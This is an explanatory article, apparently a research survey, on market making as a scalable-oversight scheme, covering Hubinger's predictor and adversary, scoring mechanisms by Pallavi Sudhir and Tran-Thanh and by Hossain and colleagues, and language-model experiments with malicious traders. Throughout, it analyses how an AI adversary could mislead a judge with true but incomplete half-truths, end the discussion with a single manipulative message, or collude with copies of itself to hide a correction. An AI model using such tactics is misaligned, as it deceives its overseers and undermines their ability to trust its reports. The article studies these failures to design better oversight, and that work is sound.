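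Shah also asked, "But then how do you train the system?" Hubinger started with a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely when it has earned a reward, and Shah expected this part to fail. He guessed that, in the coin example, training would not end with a truthful predictor even given unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. He thought one could prove convergence for debate, because debate is a zero-sum game. In market making, the adversary doesn't face a well-defined problem of that kind, since developers want it to ignore later steps even though each argument changes what it sees next.

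Hubinger offered no proof that training would converge. Shah said he might write some simple code to run the coin example. The question is still open because the later implementations don't train their models. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version with existing language models and left out the training steps. *From Competition to Coordination* also relies on prompting alone. Its models exchange arguments and forecasts, but no reward changes how they behave on the next question.

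The most relevant formal result, from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), concerns a single learner whose environment responds to its policy as well as to its individual actions. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts a person's choice and sets the prizes accordingly. The adversary is in a similar position because the predictor adapts to the adversary's policy.

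A policy is "ratifiable" if every action it takes is the best one for an agent known to follow that policy. Always using argument A is not ratifiable, because a predictor that expects A makes B more profitable. Using A and B equally often is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues proved that value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings, can converge only to ratifiable policies. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases the learner normally can't converge to it and so never settles.

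This supports Shah's doubts because it shows that a learner can fail to reach a stable point even when one exists. It doesn't resolve the coin example, which has two learners, and Hubinger's policy gradient method is not value-based.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes the result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning the value of each action in a fixed environment. That remedy would be awkward for market making, because an adversary that compared whole policies would consider how the predictor adapts to each one, which Hubinger wants to prevent.

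### Limiting the effect of one argument

Honest behaviour is easier to sustain when no single contribution changes the outcome much. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, designed a prediction market that can use the evidence its traders submit to settle their bets. Traders might bet on which of two language models is better at a task and submit test questions as evidence. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, it calculates each model's share of correct answers and draws the winner at random, giving the model with the higher share a better chance.

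A trader could hold back evidence to influence the draw, much as the adversary can hold back a coin, but the market limits the effect of this. Suppose the market collects 1,000 questions and sets the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to 1. Replacing a question that only the first model answers correctly with one that only the second answers correctly then changes the chances by at most 0.0005. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who reports honestly and submits everything always comes within a small margin of the best possible result, whatever the other traders do.

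Because the winner is drawn at random, a model that gets all 1,000 questions right against a rival that gets none right still wins only 73% of the time at that temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes its win almost certain, and one question can then change its chance of winning by up to 0.005.

Market making has no such limit, because one adversary writes every argument and is rewarded most when a single argument changes the forecast a lot. The proof also assumes that traders can withhold evidence but can't fabricate it, and Hossain and colleagues need a separate procedure to check what traders submit.

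### Stable but false answers

Hubinger said he wasn't sure the answer would be good even if training worked perfectly and the predictor reported exactly what the judge would think after hearing every argument. Some false arguments might convince people more than any true argument does, even after those people have heard every possible counterargument.

In the audit, the judge might firmly believe that a widely used currency library can't contain a rounding fault. The adversary shows the faulty line, and the judge assumes the adversary has misread it. If nothing the adversary says changes the judge's mind, the predictor correctly forecasts a 5% chance that the judge will answer "yes" when asked whether the program has a serious fault. The adversary then earns nothing, and the program ships with the fault. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the adversary hasn't lied and the mistake is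 the judge's.

A true argument can also lose because defending it costs too much. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh analyse a related scheme that extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model speak in turn, each piece of information has a price, and the scheme scores every piece after the judge has heard them all. They prove that at equilibrium the first speaker gives information that no later speaker can profitably answer, and everyone else stays silent. If several pieces meet this condition, the first speaker picks the one that looks most valuable to the judge when presented alone.

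Their own counterexample shows that information nobody can profitably answer isn't always the best. In the audit version, the judge starts out in favour of shipping the program, which is the wrong decision. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A cheap piece of information reveals the rounding fault, but a cheap reply about the nightly check persuades the judge to favour shipping again. Only a full replay of old transactions would show that the check fails, and it costs 100. Nobody will pay 100 to gain 1, so the opening speaker, who can foresee the reply, never mentions the fault.

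Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the harm can't exceed the cost of defending the right information, but haven't proved it. In their example that limit would be 100, far more than the decision is worth. Their theorem also uses a different reward from Hubinger's and assumes a judge who reasons perfectly about probabilities, so it doesn't resolve Shah's objection to the original scheme.

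### A message that ends the discussion

The adversary might not need a better argument if it can stop the judge from reading anything after the first message, as in the commenter's example. If the predictor starts at 0.20 and that message moves the judge to 1.00, the adversary earns 0.80, the most it can earn from that starting point. Myopia doesn't prevent this, because the adversary earns the whole reward in one step.

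Another commenter imagined the message "Run out of the room!" A predictor that expects the judge to leave will forecast the verdict of a judge who left, so the damage occurs even if no real person obeys the message.

Such messages also bring back the existence problem. If the adversary has one message that leads to "yes" and another that leads to "no", only its opening message matters. The exchange then becomes the case of A and B, and the predictor ends up near 0.5 whatever the code contains.

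Suppose that such a message exists only for "yes", and that the judge says 0.40 after any other argument. With one round, the forecast settles halfway between 0.40 and 1.00, at 0.70. A longer discussion makes the answer worse here, because each extra round gives the adversary another chance to send the message. The forecast starts at 0.85 with two rounds and at 0.98 with five.

Hubinger's replies in the discussion don't offer a specific defence against this kind of manipulation.

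### Stopping rules and slow questions

The developers also have to decide when a discussion is over. *From Competition to Coordination* ends the discussion when the last three forecasts lie within 0.2 of each other, or after ten forecasts. Under this rule, forecasts of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 count as settled even though they are rising steadily.

A stricter threshold would fix that, but any rule that ends the exchange once the forecast stops moving conflicts with the equilibrium Hubinger wants. Suppose the predictor in the audit has learned to forecast the judge's settled view, 0.40, at once. The adversary mentions the rounding fault, the forecast stays at 0.40, and the exchange ends. The judge has heard about the fault but not about the nightly check, and gives a verdict of 0.70. Training then penalises the predictor for its forecast and pushes it towards forecasting what the judge thinks after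 a short discussion.

A market can also end at random. Hossain and colleagues describe an earlier market by Srinivasan and colleagues that ends with a fixed probability after each report and pays earlier participants according to the last forecast. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium even though nobody ever observes the outcome. But if the chance of ending is 10% after each report, only about one market in 200 gets past fifty reports, so a question that needs hundreds of reports would almost never get that many.

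The commenter who gave the example of a reader in 1690 pointed out that slow questions are a problem even if the developers wait for the judge to settle. Training can't wait for centuries, so the developers would have to discard any question that takes too long. Suppose every remaining question settles within 20 rounds. One predictor might learn to forecast the judge's settled view, and another the judge's view at round 50. They give the same answers on every training question, so they have the same loss. They differ only on questions that take longer than 50 rounds to settle, such as whether liberal democracy is a good idea.

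Hubinger would call the round-50 predictor an inner alignment failure, meaning the model has learned a different aim from the one its loss describes, though he found the distinction murky. If a model did learn to report the judge's view after some number of rounds, he guessed that it would have no fixed cutoff and might average over discussions of random length, with long ones exponentially rarer. If the average length were 20 rounds, a discussion of 2,000 rounds would have practically no influence on the answer, so the reader of 1690 would mostly get the opinions of that time.

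Judges could help by staying uncertain until they had thought a question through, but the commenter suspected that most people find this hard. He was worried about urgent decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to support a system of government run by AI, or how to respond when a hostile superintelligence demands most of humanity's resources. Hubinger said he would rather avoid irreversible decisions while people are still working things out, and hoped that more capable and honest AI systems would eventually help with such decisions, but he conceded that waiting might not be possible.

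## Rewarding an argument after all the replies are in

In market making, the adversary earns its reward as soon as the forecast moves, before anyone has replied to its argument. A well-trained predictor would allow for the replies in advance, but nobody has shown that training produces such a predictor. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose waiting until the discussion is over to work out what each argument was worth.

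### Why a half-truth pays

Their motivating example, which has an uncertain event and two facts about it, can be restated using the audit. Suppose the judge must state the probability that the payments program has a serious fault, and will later receive a logarithmic score for that forecast. The judge starts at 0.1. The sub-agent has found that currency conversions round in the customer's favour, which on its own would raise the judge's probability to 0.4. It has also found a nightly check that reverses most of the gains. A judge who knew both facts would say 0.2.

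Now suppose the sub-agent earns whatever its message seems to be worth right after the judge has heard it. If it mentions only the rounding, the judge believes 0.4, and the expected gain from having raised the forecast is

$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1}+0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx 0.31.$$

If it mentions both facts, the judge believes 0.2, and the expected gain is

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.9}\approx 0.04.$$

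So the sub-agent earns seven times as much by leaving out the nightly check. Cross-examination wouldn't expose a lie, because everything the sub-agent said is true.

A judge could sometimes detect the omission. In the paper's numbers, there is no such check two times out of three, and a judge who learned about both the rounding and the lack of a check would say 0.5, which is worth about 0.51 to the sub-agent. A sub-agent that had looked for a check and found none would therefore report that. If the judge knows that the sub-agent looked, it can infer from the sub-agent's silence that there is a check. The half-truth works when the judge doesn't know what the sub-agent looked for, which is likely with 40,000 lines of code.

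### Scoring every message at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their remedy the marginal value mechanism. This is the scheme, mentioned earlier, in which copies of one model speak to the judge in turn. All the copies have the same information. After each message, the developers note what the judge would decide on the basis of the messages so far. The exchange ends when the next copy expects to do no better by speaking than by staying silent. The judge, who has now heard everything, estimates what each change of decision was worth. Each copy earns the value of the change it caused, minus the price of its message:

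$$R_n=\mathbb{E}\left[U(a_n)-U(a_{n-1})\mid\text{all messages}\right]-c_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the judge's decision after message $n$, $U(a_n)$ is the value of that decision, and $c_n$ is the price, which can stand for the cost of producing the information.

When the decision is a forecast, the reward takes a simpler form. Let $q_n$ be the forecast after message $n$ and $f$ the judge's belief at the very end. If messages are free,

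$$R_n=f\log\frac{q_n}{q_{n-1}}+(1-f)\log\frac{1-q_n}{1-q_{n-1}}.$$

Suppose one copy mentions the rounding and another then mentions the nightly check, so that $f=0.2$.

| Message | Forecast moves | Score gain if there is a fault | Score gain if there is none | Reward, valued at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.39 | −0.41 | −0.05 |
| Nightly check | 0.4 to 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
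| Both together | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.04 |

The last column weights the two score gains by 0.2 and 0.8. The copy that gave only one of the two facts loses 0.05, and the copy that corrected it gains 0.09. A copy that gave both facts at once would have earned 0.04, so a copy that expects a correction scores higher if it mentions the check itself.

The value $U$ can measure any decision, such as whether to ship the program, delay it or rewrite one module. Hubinger's adversary earns a reward for moving the forecast in either direction, but in this mechanism a move earns a reward only if the judge still considers it an improvement at the end. The mechanism also has no separate predictor, so the copy that speaks first has to work out which claims the judge will still accept after the replies.

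The reward still depends on the judge. If the judge misunderstands the nightly check and stays at 0.4, the correction earns nothing and the half-truth earns its full 0.31.

### Swinging the belief earns nothing

Adding up the rewards in one exchange cancels every decision except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n=\mathbb{E}\left[U(a_N)-U(a_0)\mid\text{all messages}\right]-\sum_{n=1}^{N}c_n$$

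Such a sum is called telescoping, and it removes the extra profit of Christiano's patient seller, who earned 2.0 instead of 0.4 by moving the buyer's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, down to 0.1 and back to 0.9. With the hindsight reward and a final belief of 0.9, the three moves earn about 0.37, −1.76 and 1.76. The total is 0.37, the same as for a single move from 0.5 to 0.9.

The same cancellation appears in prediction markets. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market scoring rule that lets anyone replace the current forecast. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. The sponsor's total cost depends only on the initial and final forecasts, so a hundred participants cost no more than one who ends at the same forecast. The two middle columns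 of the table above show Hanson's payments with and without a fault. The marginal value mechanism averages them using the judge's final belief, because nobody will observe the outcome.

When the judge's final belief stands in for whether the code has a fault, a speaker can influence what their argument is scored against. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) analyses this problem in a market that rewards each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, measured against the last forecast. It shows that a forecaster may want to push the last forecast towards certainty, because confident forecasts that agree score better than uncertain ones that agree. Before the previous forecast's score is subtracted, a forecaster scores −0.33 if their forecast and the last one are both 0.9, and −0.69 if both are 0.5.

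Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by putting enough independent information between a forecaster and the last forecast. The final few participants receive a flat fee, and everyone earlier knows that several people with their own information will speak afterwards. Suppose each later participant has an independent hint that is right 70% of the time. By the bound they prove, 45 such hints are enough to keep the expected last forecast within 0.01 of a forecaster's own belief, even if that forecaster misreports.

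Copies of one model can't provide this protection, because they all have the same information. If one copy misleads the judge, correcting the judge depends on another copy choosing to reply.

Shared knowledge removes one reason for traders to withhold information. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that, under a market scoring rule, traders reveal their information immediately if the pieces are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is worth less when the others are known. If the pieces are complements, each worth more when the others are known, traders wait as long as possible. Suppose the question is whether two hidden coins match, and each of two traders has seen one coin. The first to speak leaves the forecast at 0.5 and earns nothing, while the second makes the answer certain and earns $\log 2\approx 0.69$, so both would rather wait. A model that has seen both coins can reveal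 them together.

### Why the number of speakers has to stay open

Swinging the judge's belief no longer earns the copies extra reward, but their total reward still depends on where the discussion stops. If they stop after the rounding, the judge's final belief is 0.4 and the total is 0.31. If one of them mentions the nightly check, the total is 0.04. Two copies that shared their rewards would therefore both keep quiet about the check.

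Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that any fixed group could collude like this, because the game isn't zero-sum. They leave the number of speakers open so that another copy can always enter and earn 0.09 by mentioning the check. The copy that told the half-truth could try to buy silence, but every potential entrant would want at least 0.09. After paying two of them, it would keep about 0.13, but after paying three, it would keep 0.037, less than the 0.044 it could have earned honestly.

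This works only if each copy maximizes its own reward rather than the group's total. A correction earns the copy that makes it 0.09 but lowers the total by 0.27, so a copy maximizing the total would stay silent. Any newcomer is a copy of the same model and may reason the same way. The mechanism therefore needs a restriction on the copies' objectives, much as market making needs a myopic adversary. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that the possibility of a newcomer should prevent collusion, but they don't prove it.

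### Testing the equilibrium theorem

According to the theorem, at equilibrium the first copy gives the most valuable-looking information that no later copy could gain by extending, and the later copies stay silent. In the audit, the first copy would mention the rounding and the nightly check together, so the developers could use its message without running the rest of the discussion.

The proof uses backward induction, which starts from the last move of a game and works back to the first. But the number of speakers is open, so there may be no last move. The definition of information that nobody can profitably extend has the same problem, because applying it requires following each chain of replies to its end. Under the literal definition, no chain ends, because any addition with a value of zero or more counts as an extension, and silence has a value of exactly zero. Requiring a value above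 zero would fix this, but a discussion in which every reply has a profitable answer would still go on forever.

A fixed limit would give the proof a last move, but nobody could reply to whoever made that move. If only one copy may speak, it tells the half-truth and earns 0.31. A random ending, like the one in Srinivasan and colleagues' market, avoids this because nobody knows who will speak last. Telling the half-truth would then be worthwhile only if the chance of ending before anyone could reply was more than about one in four.

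A minimum price per message seems more promising. Suppose every message costs at least 0.01 and the best decision is worth at most 1 more than the worst. The telescoping sum then can't exceed 1 minus the total price, so if more than 100 copies speak, at least one makes a loss. Because the copies share the same information, each can foresee the rest of the exchange in equilibrium and won't speak at a loss. Equilibrium discussions would then be finite, although someone would still have to prove that an equilibrium exists.

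The proof also skips a step. According to the proof, it would contradict the equilibrium if a later copy could profitably extend the first message, but that extension might be part of the equilibrium. The missing step is a reason for the first copy not to leave such an opening. The telescoping sum provides one, because the first copy could include the reply in its own message and collect the later copy's profit too. Mentioning the rounding alone earns −0.05 and mentioning both facts earns 0.04, a difference of the 0.09 that the correction would have earned. The theorem is therefore probably right for discussions that must end, but the published proof doesn't cover the open-ended discussions that are supposed to prevent collusion.

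### When defending the truth costs too much

Prices can change the result even in the small example. Suppose mentioning the rounding is free, but showing that the nightly check exists costs something.

- Below about 0.044, the first copy gives both facts, and the judge ends at 0.2.
- Between 0.044 and 0.092, giving both facts would lose money, but correcting a half-truth would still be profitable. The first copy stays silent, and the judge remains at 0.1.
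- Above 0.092, a correction no longer pays. The first copy tells the half-truth, earns 0.31 and leaves the judge at 0.4.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's own counterexample is an extreme case of silence. Only a replay can defend a decision worth 1, and running it subtracts 100 from a copy's reward. Suppose a copy reveals the fault, another answers with the nightly check, and the discussion stops there. The judge concludes that shipping was right, so revealing the fault earns −1 and the misleading reply earns 1. Replaying the old transactions would reverse the two rewards, but the copy that ran the replay would end up with $1-100=-99$, so the first copy says nothing.

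If the replay cost only 0.5, a copy could run it in answer to the misleading reply and earn 0.5. Whoever gave the misleading reply would then lose 1, so the possibility of a replay would be enough to deter anyone from giving it. The first copy could reveal the fault and earn its reward of 1, and nobody would have to run the replay.

The cost of a defence therefore matters only relative to the stakes. If a wrong decision cost the company 150 instead of 1, the replay would be worth running at 100 and would reveal the truth. In this example the mechanism can never lose more than about 100, because the defence would be worth its cost if it prevented a larger loss. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that this limit holds in general. It would be little help to a company with many decisions worth 50 each and a replay that costs 100 every time.

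### Paying for evidence in a prediction market

Hossain and colleagues add a separate payment for evidence to Hanson's rule. Traders in their evidence market can submit a forecast, some evidence or both. If the outcome turns out to be one to which trader $t$ gave probability $q_t$ and the previous trader gave $q_{t-1}$, trader $t$ receives

$$\beta_t\log q_t-\beta_{t-1}\log q_{t-1}.$$

The liquidity parameter $\beta$ converts scores into money and falls as good evidence accumulates. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a smaller $\beta$ brings the trader's score closer to zero, and the trader who submitted the evidence keeps the difference.

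The expected payment for an honest forecast has two parts:

$$\beta_{t-1}D(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1})+(\beta_{t-1}-\beta_t)H(q_t)$$

In this formula, $q_t$ and $q_{t-1}$ are whole forecasts, each giving a probability for every outcome. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected gain in logarithmic score from replacing the old forecast. This gain was 0.31 for the rounding alone. $H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain the forecast is.

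Suppose there are two possible outcomes and a trader's evidence lowers $\beta$ from \$100 to \$90. If the trader leaves the forecast at 0.5, they earn \$6.93 for the evidence. If they leave it at 0.9, they earn \$1.05 when the likely outcome occurs and \$23.03 when it doesn't, or \$3.25 on average. A trader who only submits evidence never loses money, and earns most on average when the market is most uncertain. The sum telescopes here too, so with two outcomes and an initial $\beta$ of \$100, the sponsor can lose at most \$69.

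Hossain and colleagues prove that if an outside event settles the bets, traders do best by submitting all their evidence. The proof assumes a quality score that never falls when a trader adds evidence to a submission. In such markets, they suggest asking a language model judge for its probabilities before and after each submission. The divergence between the two forecasts is the new evidence's contribution to the score.

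This brings back the fault that the marginal value mechanism was designed to fix. If a trader submits the rounding first, the quality score rises by 0.31, and submitting the nightly check afterwards adds 0.09, for a total of 0.40. Submitting both together adds only 0.04. A trader who holds both facts would therefore rather submit them one at a time, or leave out the check, than submit them together. The suggested score breaks the assumption behind the theorem. A hindsight score would give the same total of 0.04 either way, but it would give the rounding a negative value, which the proof doesn't allow. The damage is limited, since an outside event still decides the bets and the sponsor's loss is still capped.

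When the submitted evidence itself settles the bets, as with test questions for comparing language models, Hossain and colleagues instead propose scoring each question by the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right, or zero if they all get it wrong. With five models, a question that only one can answer scores 4, and a question that four can answer scores 0.25. The scores of the questions add up, so splitting a submission does not raise the total.

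A language model judge decides whether to admit each question, and traders can dispute its decision by putting up money. An auction selects one challenger, who writes a counter-argument, and the judge then reviews the whole record. If the judge changes its decision, the challenger gets the money back with a small reward; if not, the challenger loses it. Hossain and colleagues considered letting traders vet each other's evidence but rejected the idea. A trader with a bet would approve only evidence that favours that bet, and a trader who planned to submit evidence later would want to reject everyone else's, because each accepted piece leaves less money for the next.

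Their work is purely theoretical, and they acknowledge that the judge remains a single point of failure. They also assume that evidence is free to acquire, so the company can't use their theorem to predict whether anyone would pay 100 to replay the old transactions.

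## Experiments with market making in language models

So far, people have tried market making mainly by prompting existing language models to play its roles. Cameron Holmes did this in June 2024 in a project that won the scalable oversight prize in an AI alignment course. The project is a notebook of text and runnable code that uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. Holmes found that such models could act as predictor and adversary, but did not measure whether market making works.

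### One model in both roles

A larger experiment followed in November 2025. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Brendan Gho and colleagues ran a form of market making on 16 models, with each model arguing against a copy of itself.

The predictor reads a yes-or-no question and writes a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The adversary reads all this and writes one sentence meant to move the probability as far as possible in either direction. The predictor then gives a new judgment based on every argument so far. A run ends when three forecasts in a row lie within 0.2 of each other, or after ten.

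In the sample prompt, the question is whether someone acted wrongly by washing the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The predictor gives a probability of 0.0 that this was wrong. The forecast can't go any lower, so the adversary can move it only by arguing that washing dishes is immoral. Whenever the predictor is both right and certain, an adversary following its instructions can only try to mislead the predictor.

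Gho and colleagues used five sets of questions. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday moral dilemmas from online forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge and reasoning. The other two come from the ETHICS collection and cover justice and commonsense morality. The researchers measured how much each model's accuracy changed from its first answers to its final ones. The table gives the average change for each family of models, in percentage points.

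| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

One of these averages, the published −1.00 for the GPT models on justice, looks wrong. The five results average −0.31, and leaving out GPT-4.1 nano, the only one of the five models that improved, gives −1.00.

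The averages also combine very different results from individual models. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 8B (8 billion parameters) gained 13.67 points and Llama 70B gained 16.96. The other three Llama models gained only about 1 point on average, so nearly all of that family's improvement came from the 70B model. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each lost accuracy on four of the five tests, by up to 3.26 points. Outside the Qwen family, accuracy fell in 20 of the 45 combinations of model and test.

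Gho and colleagues report that medium-sized models gain the most. They suggest that small models can't make good use of the arguments, while large ones are often right already or too sure of their first answer. The Qwen models fit this pattern on TruthfulQA, where the change rises from −1.52 points for the smallest model to 13.67 for the 8B model, then drops to 5.70 for the largest. The other families don't fit it, since the smallest GPT-4.1 model gained the most on every test and the largest Llama model gained the most on TruthfulQA.

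### What the gains measure

In Hubinger's scheme, the company relies on the predictor's first forecast. This experiment uses that forecast only as a baseline. The predictor isn't trained, so its first forecast can't improve, and all the gains come from reading arguments.

The experiment also has no separate judge. The predictor gives its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's verdict, and the researchers compare that opinion with the answer key. A gain therefore means that a model corrected more mistakes than it introduced when a copy argued with it. Market making needs an adversary that can find useful arguments, so this result is relevant. But the experiment doesn't show whether those arguments would help a weaker judge, or whether they would still be honest if the adversary were rewarded for moving the forecast.

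The final answer also takes more computation than the first. A run includes 3 to 10 judgments and 2 to 9 arguments, so the model produces 5 to 19 pieces of text instead of one. A fairer baseline would give the model the same amount of computation without an adversary. For example, the model could review its own answer several times, or answer the question repeatedly and keep the most common answer.

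Some evidence suggests that extra rounds alone don't help. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had a model criticise and revise its own answers over three rounds. Its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2% on TruthfulQA and by 12.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. However, the model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the Llama 8B model in the market-making experiment didn't improve on TruthfulQA either (it lost 0.64 points). We therefore can't tell from this result how much of Qwen 8B's 13.67-point gain came from the adversary.

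Gho and colleagues prompted the adversary to argue "without making up information", and they acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not explore how well the method works with deceptive agents. This is a serious gap, because oversight is meant to get reliable answers from models that may not be acting in good faith. They also note that they tested only questions with two possible answers, where the correct one was known.

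### The claimed advantage over debate

*From Competition to Coordination* also claims that market making was consistently more accurate than debate, by up to 8%. Nothing in the paper supports this figure. Gho and colleagues don't describe how they ran the debates, which models took part or how accurate the debates were. The appendices cover the computing time, the prompts for market making and how a model's size relates to its gain, but not debate.

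The conclusion makes a weaker claim, that market making was "equivalent or superior" and that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. Without the debate results, neither version is evidence that market making is better.

### Ten copies of one trader

Begin and colleagues' main experiment is a prediction market, though they also publish a comparison with a kind of debate. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to 50 TruthfulQA questions, each with one correct and one incorrect option. The traders see the current prices and take turns over three rounds. A trader buys an answer only if its confidence in that answer exceeds the price, and it spends a share of its money equal to the difference. With a confidence of 0.9 and a price of 0.6, it spends 30%. Each trader starts with \$100 and carries its winnings and losses over to the next question.

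This is not market making, because the traders don't exchange arguments and no judge gives a verdict. But it does test whether copies of one model correct each other's mistakes, and the answer is mostly no. The correlation between two honest traders' errors was about 0.70, on a scale where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

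$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of traders and $\rho$ is the correlation. Ten traders with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding traders barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is also about 1.4. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 honest traders reached accuracies between 66.0% and 69.6%, while a model working alone reached 70.2%. The margins of error are too wide to show that the markets were worse, but adding traders did not visibly improve accuracy.

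Part of the cause seems to be preference optimization, a stage of training that makes a model favour the answers that people or other models prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8B version of Tulu 3, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70B version. Models from different families had a correlation of only 0.40.

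In market making, shared errors would weaken the adversary. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong. If the predictor is wrong about a question, the chance that a copy is wrong about it too is

$$0.3+0.7\rho,$$

which is 79% when the correlation is 0.70. If the second model comes from another family and is equally accurate, the chance is 58%. An adversary from a different family would therefore know the right answer about twice as often when the predictor needs correcting (42% of the time instead of 21%). The calculation uses traders who simply answered the question, and an adversary with a reward for finding mistakes might do better. Even so, there is a good case for using different models in the two roles, which Gho and colleagues did not try.

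A cheaper option is to give copies of a model different instructions. When Begin and colleagues gave ten honest traders different roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

### Markets with malicious traders

Begin and colleagues also told some traders to identify the correct answer and bet against it. They compared these markets with multi-agent debate, in which ten agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Unlike the two-player debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, multi-agent debate has no judge to pick a winner.

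| Honest and malicious agents | Market accuracy | Multi-agent debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Debate did better than the market when at least half the agents were honest, but worse when most were malicious. Begin and colleagues say this is because misleading arguments spread through a debate faster than honest agents can correct them. The first row needs some caution, because they report the same 67.6% for a market with no malicious traders.

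The market also has the advantage that traders' winnings and losses carry over to later questions, so a trader who usually bets against the truth becomes poorer and has less influence. This advantage has little to do with betting itself, and it requires someone to announce the correct answer after each question. The company in the audit example can't do that, so a market for audits might be less resistant to malicious traders.

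In a further test, the researchers' software cancelled malicious traders' bets whenever the price of the correct answer was above 0.65. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight malicious traders out of ten, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence, because overturning a confident market is expensive. But the traders didn't choose to hold back, and the rule that cancelled their bets depends on which answer is correct.

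That rule may also have helped the market directly. When the model is wrong about a question, the honest traders push up the price of the wrong answer. The malicious traders share the mistake but bet against what they believe, so they buy the correct answer. When the market is already right, the software keeps them out. They therefore tend to trade when their bets move the price toward the correct answer, which would explain how a market with eight malicious traders could reach 77.2% when one with none reached 67.6%.

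### The agent score difference

All these experiments measure accuracy, which depends partly on how truthful the models already are. The incentive for truth introduced earlier, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the agent score difference, measures what a scheme rewards. To measure it, experimenters tell the agent which answer to argue for in each run, so its usual honesty doesn't affect the result.

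The measure also allows a comparison with a judge who gets no help. If a judge lacks some of the agent's information, a scheme can easily raise the judge's accuracy by passing on some of that information. The agent score difference for an unaided judge measures how much an agent would gain from honesty if it were rewarded only for agreeing with what the judge already believed.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with plausible wrong answers written by a language model. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the agents were stronger models, some of which had a calculator. On a scale from −2 to 2, the unaided judge scored 1.24. To model approval training, they had the judge hear one agent argue for one answer. The score was then 1.23, so this did not increase the incentive to be honest. When the judge could also question the agent, the score fell to between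 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers suggest that the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. Debate scored highest, at about 1.4.

A positive score doesn't guarantee honest behaviour, because an agent may respond only weakly to the incentive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model this by assuming that the agent argues for the truth with probability

$$\frac{e^{\text{ASD}/\beta}}{1+e^{\text{ASD}/\beta}},$$

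where ASD is the agent score difference and a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger response to the reward. With the difference of 0.29 from their earlier example, the agent is truthful 57% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and 95% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. They use this model to estimate how well an agent would score overall, and check whether schemes favour truth more strongly as agents become more persuasive. That was the case for debate and for hearing a single argument, but they found no clear trend when the judge could question the agent.

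### Testing a trained predictor and adversary

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list market making among the schemes their method could evaluate, but did not test it. Training experiments have begun for debate, for example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The closest recent work on market making, by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, includes a working server but no trained models. Sellers on the server offer information at a price, and a language model reads the offers before deciding what to buy. The model can also buy further information to help it judge the offers.

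A proper test would train both models with Hubinger's losses and use a separate judge who can't answer the questions alone. The experimenters would need to know the answers but keep them out of training. They would then give the predictor new questions and check its first forecast against the known answers.

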